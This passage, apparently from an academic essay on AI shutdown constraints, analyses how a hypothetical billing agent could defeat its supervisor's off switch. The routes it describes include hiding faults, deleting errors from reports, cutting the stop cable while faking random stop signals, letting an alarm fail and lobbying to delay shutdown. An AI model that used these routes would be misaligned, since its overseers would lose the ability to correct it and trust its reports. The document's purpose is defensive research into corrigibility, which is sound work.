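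As a remedy, Krakovna proposes rewarding the agent for as long as the task remains done. If the billing agent earned a point for every hour that the accounts were correct, it would lose points by putting the error back. This helps only if the rule is a penalty that the points can outweigh, since an absolute rule would still forbid the repair. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also make the agent ignore other harm. They add that the remedy gives the agent a new reason to prevent its own shutdown. An agent that earns a point an hour until midnight loses six points if someone stops it at 6 p.m., whereas an agent that has collected all its points by noon loses none.

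### Doing nothing from this step on

Turner and colleagues avoid offsetting by using a stepwise baseline. At every step, they compare the agent's action with what would happen if it did nothing now, given everything it has already done. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an act *a* in state *s* by

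Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing, and *Q*ᵢ is how well the agent could still do on an auxiliary goal *i* after the act. The auxiliary goals can be random. Since an agent that has shut down can achieve almost none of them, escaping shutdown changes nearly every term in the sum. Turner and colleagues penalise increases as well as decreases for this reason. An agent that hides from its operators gains ability compared with one that shuts down, so a penalty on losses alone would miss it.

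A single-step comparison can still underrate an attempt to escape shutdown. Suppose an agent will shut down unless it disables its off switch in one of the first two steps. With the discount rate that Turner and colleagues used in their experiments, disabling the switch at the first step is worth 250 for the goal of staying on. Doing nothing at that step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next one. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas comparing with actual shutdown would make it 250. The solution is a rollout, in which the agent compares the predicted result of acting and then doing nothing for several steps with that of doing nothing throughout. In this example, the agent would stay on if it disabled the switch first, but would shut down if it did nothing throughout.

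Turner and colleagues tested versions of the method in simple grids. The table shows which versions avoided each kind of bad behaviour.

| Version | Left the off switch alone | Avoided offsetting | Avoided interfering with other processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline with rollouts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stepwise baseline without rollouts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stepwise baseline, penalising only decreases | No | Yes | Yes |
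| Starting-state baseline | No | Yes | No |
| Doing nothing from the start | Yes | No | Yes |

Doing nothing is a well-defined move in these toy problems, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of what would work in an office. They do show that a baseline can pass the off-switch test and fail the others.

The stepwise baseline also ignores harm already on its way, a fault that these tests did not cover. In Krakovna's example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the agent incurs a penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to close the door. In another example, a car that is already moving will run a red light and hit a pedestrian unless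 the agent brakes. Since the collision is now the default, braking counts as a change.

The billing agent could weaken its supervisor's control in this way without intending to. Suppose it turns on a mail filter on Monday to clear a backlog. From Wednesday, the filter will also hide fault alerts from the supervisor, and a serious fault will occur that day. The chance that she presses the button is 60% if she sees the alerts and 20% if she doesn't. On Tuesday, the agent could add an exception for alerts to the filter.

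| On Tuesday the agent | Chance of a press on Wednesday | Compared with doing nothing since Monday morning | Compared with doing nothing from Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the filter as it is | 20% | −40 points | 0 |
| Adds the exception | 60% | 0 | +40 points |

Under the stepwise baseline, a rule against lowering the press probability gives the agent no reason to add the exception, and a rule against changing the probability in either direction forbids adding it. With rollouts, the agent would notice the problem on Monday, but an absolute rule would then forbid the filter even if the agent intended to add the exception the next day. Adding the exception is a desirable form of offsetting. Krakovna suggests that undoing an effect is bad when the effect is part of the task's purpose, like the intact vase, and good when it is only a by-product, like the open door, but no baseline makes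 this distinction by itself.

Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is harmless. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent driving on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. This makes the baseline too lenient as well as unsafe. Krakovna and colleagues observe that if doing nothing on a winding road always leads to a crash, the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

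### A designated default policy

Designers could instead specify a default action for the agent. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses a function that assigns a baseline action to every state. The baseline might be the action that does least harm by some known measure, the action on which a group of automated overseers disagree least, or doing nothing. The system penalises departures from the baseline and increases the penalty after things go wrong. If the penalty is heavy enough, the agent always takes the baseline action. So if the billing agent's baseline action were to send the standard report, making the agent more cautious would make it more likely to say nothing about the second fault.

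Researchers disagree about what a default is for. Krakovna and colleagues want it to represent what would happen anyway, which may be bad, so that the agent is not held responsible for outcomes it did not cause. Lindner and colleagues want it to be a safe policy, which for a car means staying on the road. For the billing agent, these two defaults differ on the second fault. Nobody would tell the supervisor about it anyway, so the first default gives a press probability of 20%. A safe policy would report the fault, which would make the probability 60%.

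Thornley's theorems about the shutdown button depend on the same choice. In Thorstad's restatement, a press has probability *g* if the agent leaves the button alone, and *g* is an input to the model. But an agent that reports to its supervisor every evening has to choose what to include, and *g* could be 20% or 60% depending on what the agent can omit and still count as leaving the button alone.

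A default policy could come from experts, although Lindner and colleagues warn that writing one takes a long time and is not always feasible. Turner has suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what should normally happen. For example, the billing agent might be compared with an average clerk. This would work for deleting errors and cutting cables, which average clerks don't do. It would work less well for faults that only a very capable agent can detect. The clerk would not have found the second fault and so could not have reported it, which means the agent's silence would match the default.

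The rule also exempts anything the designers put in the default. If the standard report opens with a flattering summary of the agent's work, that summary never counts as interference, no matter how much it reassures the supervisor. Armstrong and colleagues' hypothetical button has the same weakness because it depends on a default policy.

Even a well-chosen default leads to different results on different occasions. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who has a 10% chance of walking into a room and knocking over a vase. The agent should not stop this person in the 10% of cases, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. They therefore want to compare the agent's conduct with what would have happened on that occasion, rather than with an average over all occasions. In a simulation, researchers can do this by replaying the same random events. It is unclear how to do it for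 a real supervisor, whose decision may depend on a chance event such as a phone call from an auditor.

### An overseer who knows what the agent knows

The baselines so far vary what the agent does. Another approach keeps the agent's act fixed and varies what the overseer knows. Let *O*⁺ be everything relevant that the agent knows, presented so that she has time to consider it. The comparison is then between

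P(*H* = 0 | do(*a*)) and P(*H* = 0 | do(*a*), do(*O* = *O*⁺)),

where *O* is what she observes.

This baseline fits most people's judgements about the billing agent better than the others. Silence about the second fault lowers the press probability from 60% to 20%. The repair doesn't change the probability, because a supervisor who knows everything about it is as satisfied as one who has seen only the result. The honest explanation doesn't change it either, because she would already know its contents under the baseline. Deleting the error lowers the probability from 12% to 5%, and probably by more, since a fully informed supervisor would also know that the agent had doctored its report. This baseline is stricter than Carey and Everitt's vigilance, under which her decision is judged by the information available to her.

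The baseline seems too lenient on the query, which halves the chance of a press but comes out only two points below the baseline. The gap is small because a supervisor who knew that the error was harmless would have been less likely to press anyway. Ordinary conduct is eight points above the baseline for the same reason. If the rule also covers acts that make a press more likely than it should be, the agent has to explain harmless errors as well as avoid hiding them.

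An agent could also satisfy the comparison by deceiving its supervisor. Suppose it wants to hide the second fault and calculates that, if it disclosed everything, she would press the shutdown button 60% of the time. It could invent another problem that alarms her just as much. The probability of a press would match the baseline, but she would be deciding based on false information. Designers should therefore use the baseline to detect whether she lacks important information, and require the agent to give it to her.

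Because the baseline depends on what the agent knows, the agent could also lower it from 60% to 20% by switching off its own checks, which would leave it with no faults to disclose. To prevent this, the designers would have to include what the agent would have known if it had carried out its usual checks, and defining "usual" again requires a default policy.

The firm can estimate this baseline without relying on the agent. An auditor could read the agent's logs on randomly chosen evenings and brief the supervisor before she decides. If she presses the shutdown button much more often on those evenings than on others, the agent's reports are leaving out something that matters to her. The test would reveal only what the auditor can find in the logs, and it would take up some of the labour that the agent was supposed to save.

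### Stopping work that others rely on

Besides staying silent, an agent can interfere by omission when it stops doing a job that keeps the means of shutdown working. Suppose the firm also has the billing agent maintain the alarm that warns its supervisor of serious faults, which involves recharging the alarm's battery every evening. If the agent stops recharging it, the alarm fails, and on an evening with a serious fault the chance that the supervisor presses the shutdown button falls from 60% to 20%. The stepwise baseline detects no interference, since stopping work is the same as doing nothing.

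In the discussion of Krakovna's post, a reader asked whether impact measures can distinguish killing someone by not acting from merely not acting. Krakovna replied that they don't make such judgements. If the person would also have died had nobody deployed the agent, the death is not part of the agent's impact. This is reasonable if the agent is a bystander. But the firm put the agent in charge of the alarm, and the firm would presumably have asked a technician to look after the alarm if it hadn't had the agent.

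Philosophers have long debated whether doing harm is worse than allowing it, and how to tell the two apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* discusses one proposal, that an agent does harm if the harm would not have happened had the agent never existed, and otherwise only allows it. This is another form of the never-switched-on baseline, and it has two well-known counterexamples.

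In the first, from Shelly Kagan, a king refuses to feed his younger brother, who starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and had plenty to eat. The test implies that the king killed his brother, although the king seems only to have let him die. The alarm case has the same structure, because the agent's neglect counts as doing harm only because of who would otherwise have had the job. If the firm would have left the alarm to decay, the same neglect would count as merely allowing it to fail.

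In the second, from Frances Howard-Snyder, an SS officer called Franz tortures someone to death. If he had stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. The test implies that Franz merely allowed the death, which is absurd. This matters for AI agents because a firm may run many copies of one system. If a second copy would have deleted the error whenever the first did not, the chance of a press is 5% whether or not the first copy deletes it. Each copy could truthfully report that it made no difference. A rule for such agents has to compare the combined effect of their actions with what would happen if none of them interfered.

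McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, offers a different test for cases where someone withdraws protection. Withdrawing it counts as killing if the protection was already working, complete and self-sustaining, and as letting die if it was still in progress and needed further contributions from the person who withdrew it. On this test, unplugging an alarm that runs by itself is doing harm, while no longer charging an alarm's battery is only allowing harm.

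That classification may be right, but a shutdown rule should cover both acts, because the supervisor loses her warning either way. The encyclopedia also notes that people can arguably do harm through inaction, as when an actor spoils a performance by failing to turn up. His absence differs from that of everyone else who stayed at home because the company was relying on him. The supervisor likewise relies on the billing agent once it has taken over the alarm. If the agent is going to give up the job, it should keep charging the battery until someone else has agreed to take over.

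### What people predict and what they are owed

A baseline that includes the work an agent is supposed to do is no longer a neutral prediction. Philosophers call such a baseline "moralised", and they have argued about it most in connection with coercion. A threat makes someone worse off if they refuse a proposal, and an offer makes them better off if they accept it, so both definitions need a baseline. In a 1969 essay, Robert Nozick proposed using the normal and expected course of events, where "expected" means partly what people predict and partly what morality requires.

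What someone predicts will happen can differ from what ought to happen. In one of Nozick's cases, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer compared with what the slave predicts, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him.

Suppose the billing agent has hidden faults from its supervisor for a year. It now offers to report tonight's fault if she promises to leave the agent running until Friday. She gains by accepting if the baseline is the silence she has come to expect. But if the baseline is the disclosure she is owed, the agent is withholding information to avoid shutdown. A purely predictive baseline also rewards an agent for continuing to hide faults, because the longer it does so, the more its silence becomes the expected behavior.

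David Zimmerman and other critics objected that moralised accounts get the explanation backwards. We want to say that a proposal is wrong because it is coercive, but on a moralised account we have to know what the person is owed, and so whether the proposal wrongs them, before we can call it coercive. Moralised accounts also have trouble with justified threats. A police officer who threatens a thief with arrest certainly seems to be coercing him, although the thief has no right to go free.

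The charge of circularity is less serious for a designer than for a philosopher, because the firm doesn't need its rule to explain why interference is wrong. It can write duties to report faults and charge the alarm into the agent's job description, then use those duties as the baseline. The point about justified threats still applies. If the job description let the agent hold back fault reports until the end of the month, doing so would not count as interference, even if it kept the supervisor from pressing the button for weeks. The rule protects her only as well as the duties do, and people who disagree about those duties will disagree about whether the agent has interfered.

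### Different baselines for different clauses

A baseline has to suit the purpose of the rule. If the purpose is to avoid blaming the agent for things it did not cause, some form of inaction is a natural choice. If the purpose is to protect the supervisor's decision, the baseline should be the decision she would make if well informed. Designers can also check each candidate for perverse incentives by applying Krakovna and colleagues' test with the task reward set to zero. Any baseline that then gives the agent a reason to delete errors or alarm people is unsuitable.

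No single baseline meets every criterion, but a constraint with several clauses can use different baselines for different clauses. Obedience needs no baseline, because it requires that a request stop the agent with certainty. Carey and Everitt's non-obstruction compares the agent's policy with shutdown itself. The starting state works better for a clause against tampering than it does elsewhere, because the supervisor wants the cable to stay as the firm installed it. That baseline needs to change only when she changes the mechanism herself. For an alarm that needs regular maintenance, the baseline should be a default policy that includes the maintenance.

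The informed overseer is the best comparison for reports, since it distinguishes silence and deletion from honest explanation and repair. The routine query needs a different comparison, because it takes the supervisor's time without keeping any facts from her. The designers could ask whether she would have read the report if the agent had held the query until morning. This stepwise comparison is safe in this case because waiting does no harm.

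The clauses on information and attention can conflict. An agent that reports everything it knows satisfies the first, but may break the second by leaving its supervisor no time to think. The firm could limit the length of the report and require the agent to list the most serious faults first, but the agent would then have to predict which faults would change the supervisor's mind.

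## How the constraint depends on the agent's model of the world

An agent uses a model of its supervisor, the office and the button to predict her decisions. A formal constraint refers to variables in that model, such as *H* for the request and *S* for the shutdown, but the firm cares about the actual supervisor, her decision and the physical button. Whether the constraint protects them depends on the agent's ontology, the set of objects, variables and causal links it uses to represent the world.

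Recent formal work represents the shutdown request in different ways. Nayebi gives the agent an action called OFF that always takes it to a state where nothing further happens. Benavoli and colleagues have the human's command reach the agent as a variable in a message. Both start from an unambiguous symbol and leave open how it relates to anyone's decision. Thorstad replaces the button with a general shutdown request, which people can make with or without pressing something. That is closer to what people want, but the agent then has to recognise a request in any form.

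### Four variables behind one press

A press of the billing agent's button involves at least four events. The supervisor judges that the agent should stop, her hand presses the button, the button sends a signal, and the agent's computer receives it:

judgement → hand → signal sent → signal received.

If the agent behaves as usual, each variable has a 20% chance of being "stop" tonight. Suppose a constraint protects a variable by forbidding the agent to change that chance. The table shows the chances after each of several acts.

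| Act | Judgement | Hand | Signal sent | Signal received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the error from the report | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Lock her out of the office | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Swap the button for a dummy | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Cut the cable | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Lock her out, and have the button send "stop" on a random 20% of evenings | 20% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Cut the cable, and feed the computer "stop" on a random 20% of evenings | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

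A constraint on her judgement forbids only the deletion, because nothing else in the table changes what she thinks. A constraint on whether she presses the button also forbids locking her out, but it permits the dummy button and the cut cable. If the constraint protects the signal sent, the agent may cut the cable, or lock her out and send signals in her place. If it protects the signal received, the agent may cut the cable only if it supplies its own "stop" on one evening in five.

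The act in the last row satisfies all four constraints, yet her decision no longer has any effect. The constraint therefore has to protect the links between the variables, so that her hand, the signal and the computer follow whatever she decides.

The test for obedience, which sets *H* to 0 by intervention, also depends on which variable *H* is. If *H* is the signal received, do(*H* = 0) puts "stop" directly into the computer, so an agent that has cut its cable still passes. If *H* is the supervisor's judgement, the same agent fails because her decision never reaches it. Carey and Everitt define *H* as the human's request, which could mean either. The firm cares about her judgement, but the agent cannot observe it, and she may change her mind on the way to the button. A workable rule would have the agent respond to the signal it receives and forbid it to break any link between her judgement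 and that signal.

An agent may damage its shutdown button even if it gains nothing directly by influencing the button's signal. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a paperclip-making agent that receives corrections and stop commands through an input terminal. The design removes any direct gain from influencing the signal that reaches the agent's computer. But the agent's model includes the terminal's metal and electronics in a separate variable for the rest of the world, so the agent might still take the terminal apart for spare parts or turn it into paperclips. The paper proposes putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping cheaper parts and scrap near the factory, so that dismantling the terminal is unprofitable.

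Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, protects the last link by having an operations centre regularly send a signed message that permits the agent to continue. The agent treats the absence of a message as a press of the shutdown button, so cutting the cable would stop it. To stay on without permission, it would have to steal or crack the signing key, which designers can make very difficult. This does not help a supervisor who is locked out of the office while the centre keeps sending permission, unless she has to renew the permission herself every evening.

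### Coarse and fine diagrams

Designers can also define interference by the route an influence takes, as path-specific objectives do. The available routes depend on how detailed the causal diagram is. The table applies two such constraints to the billing agent, each with a coarser and a finer diagram. In the table, "falsifying the ledger" means altering the firm's records to hide the error.

| Constraint | Diagram | Fix the error | Delete it from the report | Falsify the ledger |
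|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence through her beliefs | Omits her beliefs | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| No influence through her beliefs | Includes her beliefs | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Influence only through the accounts | Has one variable for the accounts | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Influence only through what customers are charged | Separates charges from ledger records | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |

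All four diagrams could be accurate, since a diagram may leave out intermediate steps. But adding her beliefs to the diagram makes the first constraint forbid everything instead of permitting everything. The constraint in the last row treats these acts sensibly, but it forbids the honest explanation, which reaches her by the same route as the deletion. The diagram would need a variable for whether the report is accurate to distinguish the explanation from the deletion. Designers would then have to define accuracy themselves, because the path doesn't define it.

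Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, describe a diagram that supports opposite conclusions about whether a recommender system has an incentive to change its users' opinions. Everitt and colleagues had proposed scoring the system on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Their diagram has no path from the recommended posts through the user's changed opinions to the score, so the system appears to have no such incentive. But engineers often build these user models from past clicks, which already reflect how posts change people. If people began to react differently, the predictions would change, and so would the system's choices. Kenton and colleagues count this as goal-directed influence, although the diagram is the same however the engineers built the model.

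Their other example is an actor–critic system, in which a critic tries to predict the reward each action will earn and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. If the diagram treats only the critic as an agent, the system seems to have no incentive to influence its surroundings or its reward. A coarser diagram that treats the actor and critic as one agent shows both incentives. The correct detailed diagram contains two agents, but the standard definition of a control incentive applies only to diagrams with one agent.

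Designers who define a constraint by paths should therefore also specify the diagram, and check whether the constraint still forbids the same actions when they add or merge variables. Otherwise, an agent that learns its own diagram could change what the constraint forbids just by learning more.

### When the agent replaces its model

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) says that an agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new model of the world in which its goal may no longer be well defined. For example, an agent that uses classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that doesn't refer to atoms, it has to work out what its goal now means.

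De Blanc proposes translating the new model into the old one. If *U* scores each state in the old model, and φ assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states, then the agent scores a new state by averaging *U* over that distribution. To find φ, de Blanc searches for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible, both about the effects of actions and about what the agent's sensors will show.

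In the test case, an agent believes that a corridor has four positions, then discovers that it has five. Its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The best translation from ten runs matched each end in the new model with the same end in the old one, and divided the new middle position almost equally between the two old middle positions (0.503 and 0.496). The right-hand end therefore still scored 1 and every other position scored 0. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states and becomes impractical for large ones.

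Suppose the billing agent starts with a model in which the supervisor either presses or does not press, and then learns about the four-step chain. It has to translate new states, such as "she pressed, but the cable was already broken", into the terms of its old model. In that state, its sensors show what they would show if she hadn't pressed, and it behaves the same way, so a translation chosen to match predictions would probably count the state as "no press". After that translation, the constraint would protect only the signal the agent receives.

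Divided translations are also harder for a constraint than for a goal, because a goal can use an average, while an absolute constraint has to either permit an act or forbid it. For example, if the supervisor says "hold on while I check", this might translate into half a press in the new model. The agent could pause to be safe, since a short pause would do a billing firm little harm. It is less clear whether talking the supervisor out of the pause would count as preventing a shutdown.

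Designers can avoid the crisis by defining the agent's goal in terms of its raw inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc objects that the inputs are only a proxy for the outside world and that the agent may manipulate them. A shutdown constraint involves the same trade-off, because the signal the agent receives is the variable most likely to remain defined when its model changes, but the constraint exists to protect the supervisor's judgement.

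### Connecting a variable to the thing it names

Even if the agent never changes its model, something has to connect the variable *H* to the supervisor. This is an instance of the symbol-grounding problem, which concerns how symbols inside a system come to refer to things outside it. Armstrong and colleagues concede that fully defining many uninfluenceable learning processes could require solving this problem, which they consider far beyond the scope of their paper. Their proofs apply to whatever the child in their example counts as asking a parent, so if the child's definition of "mother" included a recording of her voice, the recording could determine the child's career.

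*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* grounds a model in sensor readings by requiring its predicted readings to closely match the real ones for every situation and action, even if the rest of the model is almost a black box. This method can ground "the stop signal has arrived", which a sensor can detect, but it cannot ground "she has decided to stop the agent" in the same way, because no sensor reads her decision directly.

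The model must also correctly represent the effects of the agent's own acts. A model tested only against past records can score perfectly even if its predictions don't depend on which act the agent chooses. For example, it could be a giant lookup table of what followed each recorded situation. In such a model, the probability of a button press is the same for every act, so a constraint that compares P(*H* = 0 | do(*a*)) for different acts permits all of them. According to the 2021 paper, a preference for simpler models should prevent this in most cases, especially if the records include random actions. An overseer may not want a working agent to experiment at random with her button, so it would be better to collect those records in a simulation.

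### Presses the agent thinks impossible

Some definitions are undefined when the agent is certain what the overseer will do. The probability of *A* given *B* is P(*A* and *B*)/P(*B*), which has no value if P(*B*) = 0. The compensation in utility indifference relies on averages that use these conditional probabilities, so it is undefined if the billing agent is certain that its supervisor will not press the shutdown button on a Friday.

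Holtman encountered the opposite case in a simulated car factory, where a press was certain to come. Petrol cars score 2 each until people press a button to end their production, and −2 afterwards. Electric cars always score 1. The agent makes ten cars per step. People will press the button after six steps, but the agent can give up one car in a step to lobby for an earlier or later press. It predicts perfectly, so just before the press it assigns zero probability to no press, and its expected score given no press is undefined. Holtman had the simulator replace undefined values with zero, which produced the wrong compensation, and the agent lobbied for delay. No other constant would have produced the right compensation either.

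Holtman then removed the conditions from the formula. This avoided undefined values, but the compensation now counted the last batch of cars a second time. Nine petrol cars are worth 18 before the press and −18 after it, so a press brought a bonus of 36, and agents with enough lobbying power used it to hasten the press. Holtman's own formula compares only what the agent could earn from the press onward under each objective. With this formula, the agent did not lobby at any of the five levels of lobbying power compared.

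Even this formula gave the agent a reason to manipulate its hypothetical calculations. The formula subtracts what the agent would earn if its installed objective were the plain shutdown objective. In another simulation, the agent could build a device that would detect that objective and sabotage production. It built the device because lowering the hypothetical earnings raised its compensation. An agent with mistaken beliefs about physics might build a detector that could never work, since the calculation uses only the agent's beliefs. Holtman's improved version keeps the installed objective the same in the hypothetical calculation, so the device would have nothing to detect.

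Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference gives its guarantee if, among other conditions, every request has a positive probability whatever the agent does. Causal indifference does not need this condition, because the intervention do(*H* = 0) sets the request however unlikely it is, which avoids dividing by a probability of zero.

The distinction also matters for agents that are almost certain nobody will press the button. Suppose the billing agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that someone will press the button on a Friday, and a nine-in-a-million chance that a short circuit will send the same signal. Given a signal, it is 90% confident that the cause is a short circuit, so it may prepare for a wiring fault and neglect the possibility that a worried supervisor pressed the button. Under do(*H* = 0), the chance of a short circuit stays at nine in a million. But the intervention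 also removes any explanation of why she pressed it, which the agent might need to shut down in a useful way.

### Who counts as the overseer

A model with a single overseer may not fit the firm. Suppose two managers share authority over the billing agent, and each independently has a 20% chance of wanting it stopped. If either can stop it, the chance of a shutdown is 1 − 0.8² = 36%. If both must agree, it is 0.2² = 4%. An agent that could choose which rule to assume could lower the chance of a shutdown by 32 percentage points without deceiving anyone or touching the button.

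Delegation raises a similar problem. If the constraint names a particular supervisor, it doesn't cover shutdown requests from her deputy while she is on leave. If it refers to whoever is doing her job, an agent that manages the staff calendar might be able to arrange for a lenient deputy to fill in. The ban on tampering with the list of overseers would then have to cover the staff calendar too.

The overseer may also be an institution. Holtman suggests that the button press in the car factory could represent a new law against selling petrol cars. The overseer would then be a legislature, and a constraint on influencing it would have to distinguish improper lobbying from ordinary political argument. Carey and Everitt suggest that control by a democratic process may be better than control by individual users, who sometimes make harmful requests. They add that a democratic process may make inappropriate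 requests too.

If two owners of the firm each tell the agent to ignore the other, a rule against interfering with "the overseer" does not specify whom the agent should obey. The owners could agree in advance that either can stop the agent but both must approve a restart. A dispute would then leave the agent off, which is tolerable for a billing agent but could black out a city if the agent ran an electricity grid. Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances because the desirable shutdown behaviour may vary between them.

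### Making the constraint less dependent on the model

Causal abstraction, the study of when a simple causal model can stand in for a detailed one, offers one possible remedy. Roughly, the simple model can do so if each intervention in it has the same result as every corresponding intervention in the detailed model. "The button is pressed" meets this standard while the billing agent's chain is intact, because setting any of the four variables to "stop" leads to shutdown. It no longer meets the standard if the agent cuts the cable, because then only setting the signal received to "stop" leads to shutdown.

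Designers could therefore define tampering as any act that destroys this agreement. The definition would cover every act in the four-variable table except deleting the error, which leaves the chain intact and so needs a separate rule. The evidence for this approach is limited to small examples. De Blanc's corridor example uses a similar test to match two models, and the coarse actor–critic diagram recovers the expected incentives. Neither example shows that an agent learning about an office would find suitable variables.

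Kenton and colleagues propose using experiments to identify the agents and decisions in a causal model. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. If the experimenter moves the cheese to the left on most trials and the mouse learns this, it changes direction. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not move if someone widened the pipe. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that every agent chooses optimally.

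The same test could show whether pressing the button reflects a real decision. If the firm told the supervisor that the button now only sends an email, she would use it differently, but a device that pressed it at random would not. The billing agent is harder to test because a trained system may not adapt until someone retrains it. Kenton and colleagues therefore usually count the training process as the agent, rather than the fixed policy it produces.

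Their method also needs someone to specify the variables and how to measure and change them. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that this choice is unavoidable because whether a system counts as an agent depends on a reference frame, which includes the system's boundary and the choice of causal variables. The same system may count as an agent under one plausible set of variables but not under another. Designers therefore cannot rely on a discovery method to identify the overseer's decision variable independently of these choices.

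An agent could instead learn the concept of a shutdown request from examples. Current models have learned some version of this concept, since they usually stop when asked. But in tests by Biyani and colleagues, compliance varied with the wording and signature of a request, which suggests that the learned concept does not always match the operator's.

Mechanisms outside the agent depend less on its concepts. The design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* leaves the stop mechanism out of the model the agent plans with. In that model, pressing the stop button does not stop the agent, so the agent has no direct reason to prevent a press. In the real world, separate rules stop the agent if someone presses the button, if it has run too long, or if its projected ability to achieve its goals exceeds a limit.

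But the button and the people around it remain in the planning model. The agent might plan to threaten people into making paperclips, and find that the threats work better if it first blocks their access to the button. It might also damage the stop mechanism by accident, because its model is wrong or it tries a random action. The paper concludes that no known technique provably reduces these risks to zero, and recommends several independent safety mechanisms. Engineers can at least inspect and change which signals trigger an external stop mechanism, but they may be unable to do the same for a concept of a stop command inside the agent.

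## Probability thresholds and how small influences add up

Even an agent with a good model of its supervisor can only estimate how an act will affect her decision. If the billing agent emails a customer about a late payment, the customer might phone the supervisor just as she opens the evening report. This is very unlikely, but a rule against any risk of interference would forbid the email. Doing nothing may also keep her from pressing the shutdown button, so the rule may leave the agent with no permitted options.

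Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes the same difficulty for moral theories that absolutely prohibit some kind of act. A theory that prohibits every act with any chance of being of that kind prohibits nearly everything, since whatever a person does might, for example, break a promise she has forgotten making. A theory that prohibits only acts certain to be of that kind prohibits almost nothing, since people are almost never certain. The remaining option is to prohibit acts whose probability of being of that kind exceeds a threshold between 0 and 100%. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, applies the point to AI and adds that any threshold is arbitrary, so critics can always call it too high or too low.

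### Two different thresholds

A limit of "no more than 1%" in a non-interference constraint could mean two things. A shift limit caps how far an act may move the press probability. A confidence limit caps the probability that an act is interference, under whichever definition the designers have chosen. The two are easy to confuse because both are percentages, but they permit different acts. The table applies a shift limit of 1 percentage point and a confidence limit of 5%, and counts an act as interference if it misleads the supervisor. The numbers for the last two acts are new.

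| Act | Change in press probability | Chance that it is interference | Within the shift limit? | Within the confidence limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the error | −15 points | 100% | No | No |
| Explain honestly that it is harmless | −8 points | Below 1% | No | Yes |
| Call it a "discrepancy" | −0.5 points | 40% | Yes | No |
| Email a customer | −0.01 points | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |

A shift limit relaxes the rule that the agent must not change the press probability at all. Like that rule, it needs a baseline to measure change against, and it forbids the honest explanation. A confidence limit suits definitions that classify each act as interference or not, such as those based on tampering or deception.

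Neither limit accounts for how serious the interference would be. Suppose restarting the office network has a 4% chance of disabling the shutdown button. That is within the confidence limit. On average, the restart lowers tonight's chance of a shutdown from 20% to 19.2%, which is also within a 1-point limit on changes to that chance. But if nobody notices the fault, the button could stay disabled for months.

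### How small influences add up

Suppose the billing agent performs 200 acts that each lower the press probability by 0.1 percentage points. Each act is well within the shift limit, but together they lower the probability from 20% to zero. If each act instead cuts the probability by 1% of its current value, *n* acts leave a probability of 20% × 0.99ⁿ.

| Acts so far | Each act subtracts 0.1 points | Each act removes 1% of what is left |
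|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 50 | 15% | 12.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 7.3% |
| 150 | 5% | 4.4% |
| 200 | 0% | 2.7% |

The proportional cuts never bring the probability to zero, but for roughly the first 160 acts they leave it lower than the fixed cuts do. After 200 proportional cuts, the supervisor presses the button about one evening in 37, down from one in five.

The total alone does not show that anything is wrong, because 200 good repairs could have the same effect. The chance of interference is different, since nobody wants it to grow. Suppose each act has a 0.1% chance of being interference, and the acts are independent. The chance that at least one of 1,000 acts is interference is

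1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

An agent that acts 50 times a day would reach this point in 20 working days, even though each act was 50 times safer than the confidence limit required.

The acts may not be independent. Suppose the agent sends the same sentence 1,000 times, and there is a 0.1% chance that the sentence is misleading. Either all the messages mislead or none do, so the chance of at least one misleading message is only 0.1%. The average number of misleading messages is still one, as it would be if each message had an independent 0.1% chance of misleading. But the supervisor now has a small chance of being misled every time, whereas with independent messages she would probably be misled about once.

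### The two skiers

Risks can add up over as few as two acts, and philosophers have used such a case to argue against absolute prohibitions. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, but nobody knows for certain whether he means to kill them. Suppose a theory absolutely prohibits killing the innocent, but allows the shot if the chance that he is innocent is below some threshold.

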